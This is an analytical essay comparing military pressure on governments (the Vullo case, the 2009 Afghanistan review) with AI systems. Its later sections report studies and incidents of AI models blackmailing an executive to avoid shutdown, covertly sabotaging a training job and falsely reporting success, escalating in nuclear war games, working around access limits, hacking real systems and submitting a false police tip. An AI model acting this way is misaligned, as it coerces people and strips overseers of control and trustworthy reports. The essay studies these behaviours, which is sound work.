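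Deference is the most useful addition because civilians initiate it. Beliakova's companion article, *Erosion by Deference* (2021), defines it as delegating policy tasks, typically performed by civilians, to members of the military profession. Politicians may do this to borrow the army's popularity, avoid blame or placate officers. They may assume they can take the power back later, but by then the public may see generals as authorities on policy.

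Brooks and Pion-Berlin complain that Beliakova's categories each combine several tactics. This criticism is fair for competition and insubordination, but deference is an alternative explanation, rather than a military tactic, to consider whenever a government adopts the policy its generals wanted.

### How courts tell persuasion from coercion

American judges have to weigh similar mixtures of evidence in cases about officials pressuring private companies. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024).

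Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. In February 2018, after a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of Lloyd's, which underwrote insurance for members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties in May, and in December it agreed to pay a $5 million fine.

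The appeals court considered four factors: Vullo's word choice and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the companies perceived a threat, and whether she referred to adverse consequences, which it thought perhaps the most important (p. 189). It ruled for her because it found the letters even-handed in tone and regarded the meeting as legitimate enforcement.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. It accepted the factors as "helpful guideposts" (p. 191) but objected that the appeals court had judged the allegations in isolation (pp. 194–195). For example, an insurer will read a letter about reputational risk differently if its regulator has just offered to overlook its offences. The Court added that a threat need not be explicit, and that offering to overlook offences in return for compliance can be as coercive as threatening to prosecute (p. 193).

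At that stage the Court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true, and no jury weighed them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the appeals court granted Vullo immunity because earlier law had not clearly established that conduct like hers was unconstitutional. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

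Before 2024, some lower courts asked whether an official intended to coerce, while others asked whether the pressure was strong enough to coerce. Lakier (2026) argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that *Vullo* made intent the test, so that even a mild or unsuccessful threat is unconstitutional. The Court did not expressly reject the test based on strength, so lower courts may read *Vullo* differently. Lakier's reading fits Finer's scale better, since it also covers threats that fail.

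Lakier also describes a case in which the threatened sanction was mostly publicity. Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff, wanted two credit card companies to stop serving a classified-advertising website. He had no power to prosecute them for the crimes he mentioned, but his office warned that he would hold a press conference about their ties to sex trafficking. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that this was coercion. A general who privately threatened to go to the newspapers would be doing much the same thing.

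### When the government is the target

The four factors need adjusting when an army puts pressure on a cabinet, because the state is then the target and not, as in *Vullo*, the suspected coercer.

Judges can look up a regulator's powers in the law, but an army has no legal authority over the cabinet, so a strict version of this factor would clear every general. Counting an army's physical power would instead make every request from a chief of staff blackmail. Lakier recounts that another appeals court reasoned similarly when it found the FBI's requests to social media companies coercive, however politely worded, solely because of the bureau's inherent authority. It is better to ask what the army could plausibly do in the dispute at hand. Pinochet's army could plausibly have staged a coup in 1990. American generals could not have done that in 2009, but they could have embarrassed the president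 or resigned.

The target's reaction is less reliable evidence when the target is a politician. Ministers may deny that they received a threat, as Chile's did, or exaggerate one to excuse a broken promise. A president may also feel trapped because voters trust a general more than the president. That feeling can give generals too much power, but presidents are supposed to worry about what voters think.

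References to adverse consequences need the most care. A regulator who mentions harm to a company often means harm she could inflict, while a general who mentions defeat usually means harm the enemy could inflict. For officers, this factor should cover only consequences they would choose to impose, much as *Gissel* separated an employer's forecasts from its threats. Tone is weak evidence of a threat for officers too, because they can give honest forecasts bluntly and make threats politely.

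Regulators and military officers also differ in what they may do. Governments enforce laws by coercion, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in *Vullo* that coercing a company does not by itself violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech (p. 201). Officers have no comparable right to coerce a cabinet. Vullo was also free to condemn the NRA in public as forcefully as she liked (p. 198), whereas an officer who publicly condemns a president's policy may be acting improperly.

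### Obama's review of Afghanistan strategy

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009, three months after President Obama announced a new strategy there. In late August he gave the Pentagon a confidential assessment, in which he warned that the insurgency might become impossible to defeat unless his forces gained the initiative within a year. The *Washington Post* published a leaked version on 21 September. McChrystal also wanted up to 40,000 American troops in addition to the 68,000 already there or on their way, according to a press report reposted by Small Wars Journal. The White House put his request on hold while it reviewed the strategy.

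On 18 September the McClatchy newspapers reported that officers who knew McChrystal thought he would resign rather than support a failing policy. A few days later he told the *New York Times* that he had not considered resigning.

On 1 October McChrystal spoke to military specialists in London. Burns (2009), in *McChrystal Rejects Scaling Down Afghan Military Aims*, described the speech as a public airing of the confidential assessment. McChrystal argued against narrowing the war to a hunt for al-Qaeda, an option Vice President Joe Biden had suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *Defending his goals in Afghanistan* noted that he did not explicitly plead for more troops, and that he had joined a White House strategy meeting by video the day before. Asked whether he would support a smaller campaign, he replied, "The short answer is: no." The next day Obama met him for 25 minutes aboard Air Force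 One in Copenhagen, and the White House called the talk productive (*President Obama, Gen. McChrystal Meet on Air Force One*, 2009).

Obama also wanted a fully developed plan for a narrower counterterrorism campaign. Brooks and Pion-Berlin write that McChrystal, Admiral Mullen and General David Petraeus, who headed Central Command, resisted giving him one (p. 7). In *Obama's Wars* (2010), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Mullen had also tried to keep the White House from seeing a 20,000-troop option that his deputy had helped develop. Obama complained that he had really received only one option.

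On 1 December he announced that he would send 30,000 more troops and begin withdrawing forces in July 2011.

| Act | Brooks and Pion-Berlin's category | Finer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential assessment | None, as ordinary advice | Influence |
| Leak of the assessment | Domestic political | Influence, outside normal channels |
| London speech | Domestic political | Influence, arguably outside normal channels |
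| Narrow set of options | Bureaucratic | No clear place |
| Talk of resignation | Domestic political | Blackmail if McChrystal meant it as a threat |

On the critical reading, the generals were trying to make every choice but theirs too politically damaging for Obama. Brooks writes that they seemed to underplay the political and strategic obstacles to a counterinsurgency campaign, and ignored options that might have served Obama's aims better. They also sought support in Congress and the press. If Obama refused the troops and the war went badly, voters would know that his commander had predicted it. McChrystal could have made his case at the White House meeting instead of before an audience in London.

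On the favourable reading, McChrystal sent his assessment through the proper route, and nobody has shown that he leaked it. He could reasonably have thought he was explaining the strategy Obama had approved in March, and he gave an honest answer to a direct question. The generals may have neglected the counterterrorism plan because they thought it would fail. The two sides also had more in common than the headlines suggested. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) noted that McChrystal and Senator John Kerry, who set out a rival position on 26 October, both expected the war to end with a counterterrorism strategy.

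Brooks adds that the generals seemed dismayed at being accused of boxing in the president. In 2019 McChrystal said that perhaps he should have avoided the controversy and made do with fewer troops, but that as a "technician" he had needed more to achieve his objectives. This suggests a very narrow idea of a commander's job more than a plot.

The lesson of *Vullo* is to consider these acts together. Suppose Obama initially saw a 0.2 chance that the generals were running a coordinated campaign, and then saw four signs of one. Washington produces plenty of leaks and rumours without coordination, so suppose each sign was only twice as likely with a campaign as without one. If the signs were independent, the chance would rise to 0.8. But if a single talkative staff officer was behind three of them, those three should count as roughly one sign, and the chance would be only about 0.5.

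Even a coordinated campaign of advocacy is not blackmail unless it threatens a sanction, though considering the evidence together can reveal a threat that officers have disguised. In *Vullo*, the sanction was part of the alleged bargain with Lloyd's, which gave the later letters their meaning. In 2009, the only possible threat was the talk of resignation, which came from unnamed officers and which McChrystal denied. Unless he or someone acting for him passed it on to influence the review, the generals were guilty of improper advocacy at most.

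The charge that the military gave Obama too narrow a set of options is more serious than the one about McChrystal's London speech, although the speech attracted more attention. Obama could discount the speech, but he could not easily choose a plan that nobody had worked out. By Feaver and Kohn's standard, the generals owed him a workable version of such a plan even if they expected it to fail. If Woodward is right about the 20,000-troop option, Mullen withheld work that already existed.

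Obama's final decision fits both readings. He sent three-quarters of the 40,000 troops, so the generals got most of what they wanted, but he also set a date to start withdrawing, which they had not asked for. Friend and Weiner (2022) argue that civilian control is limited "not by structure, but by choice", and Obama had several choices, including sending no more troops or replacing his commander. He spent about three months on the decision and made it himself, so he did not defer to the military in Beliakova's sense.

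According to Woodward, shortly before the announcement Obama also asked Mullen and Petraeus whether they would support the decision, and they said they would. In June 2010 *Rolling Stone* published disparaging remarks that McChrystal and his aides had made about civilian officials. Obama accepted McChrystal's resignation that week and gave the command to Petraeus. None of the other generals resigned in protest.

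## Persuasion, threats and unauthorised action by AI systems

Anyone judging the Afghanistan review has to rely on leaks, memoirs and interviews to work out what the generals did. Researchers who study AI systems have better evidence in one respect, because they can put the same system in the same situation many times, change one detail and read everything it wrote. None of their evidence comes from a deployed military system putting pressure on a government. Most of it concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. These models can hold conversations and, when connected to the right tools, send emails, write software and use websites.

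### Persuasion on political questions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale, discussed it with a model that had been told which side to take, and then rated it again. On average across versions of the experiment, their opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of a control group that had no such conversation. When the researchers went back to some participants a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

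Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring arguments to a participant's views and background, the kind of targeting many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so how developers train a model can matter more than how big it is.

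The researchers also gave the models different instructions on how to argue. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions.

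Many of those claims were wrong. When told to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or six or seven claims, were inaccurate. Across the experiments, they made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

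The errors do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy apparently suffers as a side effect of packing in more claims. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests a developer could reduce the errors without losing much persuasive power.

All of this is influence in Finer's sense, because the models threatened no sanction and participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee. The false claims do not make it blackmail, since deception is not coercion, but they do matter for Feaver's division of labour between experts and civilians. A minister who suspects a general of inflating a troop estimate has one number to question, whereas nobody can check 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes.

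The results may not apply to ministers, who have staff to check facts and rivals who will argue back. The participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long political arguments with a machine. But an official who consults a model every day for work would need no such incentive. The experiments show that models can persuade people when told to, but not whether they would try without being told. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025. Its results suggest that how developers have trained models since then affects persuasiveness more than how much larger the models have become.

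### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The title refers to harmful actions that models choose on their own while working as agents, meaning with tools and little supervision. The researchers made each model the email assistant of a fictional company, able to send emails without approval, and gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails it could read showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

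Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In one run, the model wrote to him that his wife and the board would receive evidence of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The Jerusalem Post reports that such behaviour was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Instructions against it reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

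An email like that is blackmail in both Finer's sense and the ordinary one. It contains a demand and a sanction, and it relies on the wife's grievance, much as Lindgren described. The executive faces the same choice whether or not a model has motives in the way that a person does.

The main criticism of the study is that the scenario left the model few options besides blackmail. The researchers acknowledged this, and also that they had placed the important facts unnaturally close together. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, published a month earlier, described a similar test in which the model could only blackmail someone or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it tended to use influence instead, emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

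This criticism means that the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in a real office, where such a neat opportunity would be rare. But the lack of alternatives does not make the behaviour harmless, because the model could always accept the decision. Military officers whose arguments have failed are in much the same position, and civilian supremacy depends on their accepting the decision.

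Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of runs in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This suggests that tests can understate the danger, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

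According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has since traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes separate research on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they labelled "desperation", that rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. The two findings are compatible because they address different questions, namely where a model learned the behaviour and what triggers it.

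A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), also credits Anthropic with substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Two of its five authors work for Anthropic, but they had no obvious interest in reporting that newer models, including some of Anthropic's, misbehaved in other ways. Good results on a well-known test are weaker evidence than good results on an unfamiliar one, because developers can train a model to behave well in a particular scenario without removing the tendency that caused the misbehaviour.

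Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments when the 2025 study came out, according to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). There has since been at least one real case. Lynch and colleagues recount that an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts, and one of its maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

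This was coercive, but it differs from the simulated blackmail because the agent imposed the sanction before making any threat. A published attack can still put pressure on its target if he thinks that giving in will get it withdrawn or prevent another. Otherwise, it is only retaliation. The attack also shows that an agent with an audience does not need a secret for leverage. The same was true of the Illinois sheriff who warned of a press conference.

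### Models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats by having three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones to represent accidents.

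The table shows the share of games in which each model's actions reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. In both of the games that make up GPT-5.2's 14 per cent, it chose a severe but lesser action, which the accident rule then escalated to all-out war.

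The models seldom gave way to one another. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves. The low rate may also have more to do with the targets than with the threats, since no model chose any of the game's eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, in 329 turns. Human governments do make concessions, as Aylwin's did in Chile, so the same threats might work much better on a cabinet.

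Claude's announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, its actions were more aggressive than announced 70 per cent of the time. This would be a serious fault in an adviser, because ministers trying to tell a warning from a threat depend on what the adviser says it will do. Ministers who trusted Claude because it had been honest when the stakes were low would have been misled when they rose.

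GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 per cent of games without a deadline, and its win rate was 75 per cent, compared with zero. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, testing the model only in open-ended games would have made it seem almost too restrained.

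Two 2024 studies, by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, had already found that models tended to escalate in simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, and that their answers changed considerably when the scenario changed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether models would show more restraint in other languages.

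These games are poor evidence about insubordination. The models played heads of state, who may threaten a foreign enemy without breaching civilian supremacy, and they had no superior to disobey. The instructions also gave them characters, including a leader described as unpredictable. The games do show that models can use threats, reputation and surprise quite skilfully when their role calls for it. The three models Payne tested are no longer among the strongest.

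### Sabotage after losing an argument

The experiment most relevant to civil-military relations involves no threat. Lynch and colleagues made each of 12 models the main research assistant on a fictional project at an AI company. The project team planned to train another model in a way that would remove its capacity for introspection. According to the records the researchers wrote for the scenario, the assistant had objected twice on ethical grounds. The project leader had then limited where it could post messages and told it the decision was final.

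In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably just restart it. It secretly altered the job so that the training would run normally but remove nothing. Then it reported that the training run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about unreported changes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, but many stopped or changed the job without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

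An assistant that declined to run the job and said so would have been like an officer who refuses to take part. Openly blocking the job goes further because it stops the operation, but the team can still overrule or replace the assistant. Covert sabotage takes the decision away from the team without their knowledge. The model made no demands, so its action was not blackmail. The action closely resembles what Senegal's army did with President Wade's list of generals.

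The researchers were looking for failures and refined this scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its high score should not be read as a general ranking. The sample is also small, at 20 runs per model. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, though it covertly sabotaged the project about as often when it did not write this. The scenario also gave the assistant a grievance by telling it that it had already objected, so the results do not show that a model would have objected on its own.

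In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. In some runs it helped him hide the payment. In one, it passed details to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions. This is more like Captain Crommelin's leak in 1949 than like sabotage, since the model gave other people information and left them to decide what to do. Many people would approve of the disclosure, but the same model helped conceal the fraud in other runs, so nobody could have relied on it either to obey the founder or to warn the investors.

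### Working around restrictions

Some unauthorised actions have affected real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data protected by an access code or a fee, and getting around limits on their own tool for reading web pages. Federal, state and local government agencies in the United States ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the practical effects to be minimal.

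Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task within the limits set for it, it worked around a limit instead of stopping. It did not ask anyone for anything or try to persuade anyone. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations and is also changing how it trains its models.

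Gemini's sabotage replaced the team's goal with another, whereas Claude's persistence served the goal it had been given but ignored the limits. Ignoring the limits is still disobedience, though it may sound like excessive zeal, because governments decide on limits as well as goals. A commander who wins a battle by bombing a town that the cabinet had placed off limits has overruled the cabinet, even if ministers wanted the victory. This kind of disobedience does not clearly fit any of Finer's levels, because he was mostly concerned with armies that disagreed with their governments.

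Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them access. The models kept to their assigned exercises, did not conceal what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

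The false instructions are a partial excuse, much like a soldier's honest belief that an order is lawful. But when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. That weakens the excuse considerably, at least for that model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own records and found only the four incidents of that severity. The two rates are not comparable because the test conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against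 hacking, and the task was to break into a simulated network. Most of Anthropic's records came from situations much less likely to prompt such actions. The institute's figure is the better guide to what this model may do when its task involves attacking something, and the larger search suggests that serious cases are rare elsewhere.

Unauthorised actions can also go unnoticed for months. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them in October.

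## Applying the criteria to AI systems in military service

When a general refuses an order, ministers know who has refused. An AI system that schedules supply convoys may refuse because of its developer's training, instructions from the unit that uses it, or something neither intended. A government has to find out which of these caused the refusal before it can judge whether anyone is putting pressure on it.

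### Whose pressure is it?

The pressure may come from the model, its developer or its operator (the contractor or military unit that deploys the model and writes its instructions). Comparing deployments usually narrows this down. If a model refuses a task for every operator, the cause is probably its training, but if it refuses for only one, the cause is probably that operator's instructions. A refusal that contradicts both the developer's published rules and the operator's instructions probably comes from the model itself, as Gemini's secret sabotage of a training job seems to have done.

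A developer that trains a model to refuse a task is much like the general who gives the garrisons sealed orders. The developer may be unable to change the copies already in use, but it decided earlier what they would do, so the control test should apply to that decision.

Not every trained refusal is an attempt at pressure. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The model was built for the general public, and the agency had unusual needs. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nothing in the record indicated that the agency suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic handled the problem.

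A hidden loyalty would be much harder to trace. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people with access to a model's training could make it secretly serve them. Comparing deployments might not reveal this, because every copy could behave well until those people wanted something. Any pressure on the government would then come from them, even if the government heard of it only from the AI system.

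### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military decisions. They have argued about this in two federal courts, so much of the evidence is public.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the terms for the department's work had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance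 law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and military contractors. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth wrote that the company's aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

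One argument for Hegseth's view is democratic, since Americans elect their president but not Anthropic's executives. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's justification, added that the company had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the limits. Such a requirement would be harder for commanders to plan around than a fixed limit, because the company might grant or refuse permission in the middle of an operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits.

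The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this complaint to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

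Anthropic said that military decisions belong to the department and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, because it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. In March, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost so that forces in combat would not lose them.

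In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Department of War could choose any supplier, but that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a different law. The law Lin considered covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who manipulates a product to deny its function. The majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor who openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

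The courts also read the same events differently. Lin pointed out that talk of a supply chain risk began only after the argument had become public. The D.C. Circuit majority answered, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only after it refused the contract term. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

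Part of the disagreement about a veto comes from confusing contract terms with restrictions trained into a model. A contract term cannot stop an operation by itself, because it depends on the department to keep its promise. Training affects what a model will do, and the D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company would also train its newer models. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the department would soon need those models and that they would be very different from the current one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

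This is a reasonable concern about any AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The department also tests each version before using it, though tests can miss problems.

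The harder a supplier is to replace, the stronger its veto. Suppose the uses a supplier bars are worth 15 to the department. The department will accept the limits if changing suppliers costs 20, but will switch if it costs 5. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials had fast-tracked the move to other models. Anthropic could therefore make some uses of AI slower and more expensive for the department, but it could not prevent them for long.

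### Demand, sanction and baseline

A demand is still the best sign of blackmail, and a system that declines one task and asks for nothing has not made one, no matter who trained it. Anthropic did ask for something, but it was narrower than what Gough wanted in 1914. Gough sought a promise about what the army would do in Ulster, whereas Anthropic sought a promise about how the department would use Claude, and left the department free to use another company's model. With AI, however, the demand may appear only in a contract or in the developer's training instructions, so ministers need to see both as well as what the system writes.

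The definition of a sanction needs adjusting for AI systems, because it assumes a speaker who chooses to impose a penalty, and it is debatable whether a model chooses anything. Ministers can test the system's behaviour instead. They can tell one copy that the government has dropped a disputed policy, tell another that it has kept the policy, and give both the same unrelated work. If only the second copy does the work badly, the system's cooperation depends on the government giving way, which is the feature of a sanction that matters here. Ministers could not have tested General Terauchi this way, because the test requires two copies of the same subject. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the test, as some apparently did in the blackmail experiments.

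Schelling's test counts a statement as a threat only if the speaker would prefer not to carry it out. The test cannot separate extortion from conscientious refusal in AI systems, because developers largely decide what a system is disposed to do. A developer could train a system to shut down air defences whenever parliament passed a certain kind of law. If the system announced this, the announcement would count as a warning under the test, because the system would have no contrary preference. A system's statement that it would not help with a massacre would also count as a warning.

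A trained refusal can also affect a government without any announcement. Ministers who know that their planning system will not help with a certain operation may never propose it, just as they may not propose one that they know conscripts will refuse. Nobody has threatened them, but they have fewer options. It matters a good deal whether the supplier disclosed the limit before they adopted the system, because they could then have rejected it. If they discover the limit in a crisis, they lose an option they were counting on.

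The baseline is also different for AI suppliers. Officers owe the government lawful obedience because they accepted a commission, but a company owes only what its contract and the law require. A sensible baseline for a military AI system is the performance the supplier led the government to expect. Using the contract alone as the baseline would be too generous to suppliers. If an air force rebuilt its defences around one company's model, and the company then refused to renew the contract unless the government changed its foreign policy, the company might have a legal right to leave, but it would be exploiting a dependence it had encouraged.

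By this baseline, Anthropic withheld nothing from the department, because the two limits were in the terms from the start and the department proposed the change. The department would reply that a government is entitled to use its equipment for every lawful purpose. Governments can insist on this when they buy, but it is harder to argue that a supplier threatens them by keeping terms they already accepted.

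### Timing, channels, numbers and careers

A general chooses when to speak, but a model mostly responds when someone gives it a task. If it refuses to target civilians, the refusal will probably come during a war, because that is when someone is likely to ask. The timing of a refusal is therefore weak evidence of pressure, unless tests show that the system refuses more often when the government depends on it most. The timing of changes made by the developer or operator is stronger evidence. A new restriction that arrives in a software update the night before a parliamentary vote warrants the same suspicion as Villas Bôas's tweet. In the 2026 dispute, the department set the deadline, so the timing is weak evidence against the company.

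The normal channels for companies need to be considered separately from those for their models. A serving officer who campaigns against government policy in the newspapers breaks a professional norm, but a company has no such duty of silence. Both courts accepted that the American constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. A military model that emailed journalists on its own initiative would be acting more like Captain Crommelin. Constitutions do not yet specify whom such a system may approach. Whoever deploys it should name the people it must inform when it refuses an order, including someone outside the unit that gave the order.

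When officers act in concert, it can be a sign of a pact. This criterion fails for AI because copies of one model will refuse alike without communicating. Suppose an operation needs at least 60 of 100 crews, and each crew independently has a 0.3 chance of refusing. The chance that more than 40 refuse and the operation is lost is only about 0.01. If 100 copies of one model replace the crews, and the model has a 0.3 chance of refusing this kind of task, the chance of losing the operation is 0.3.

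The government faces much the same problem as if the copies had conspired, so it should ask how much of its force depends on a single model. Using several suppliers reduces the risk, provided their models were not trained in similar ways. Copies are easier to predict than crews, because testing a few in advance can show what the rest are likely to do. Evidence of a real pact would have to come from elsewhere, such as messages between systems or an agreement among developers.

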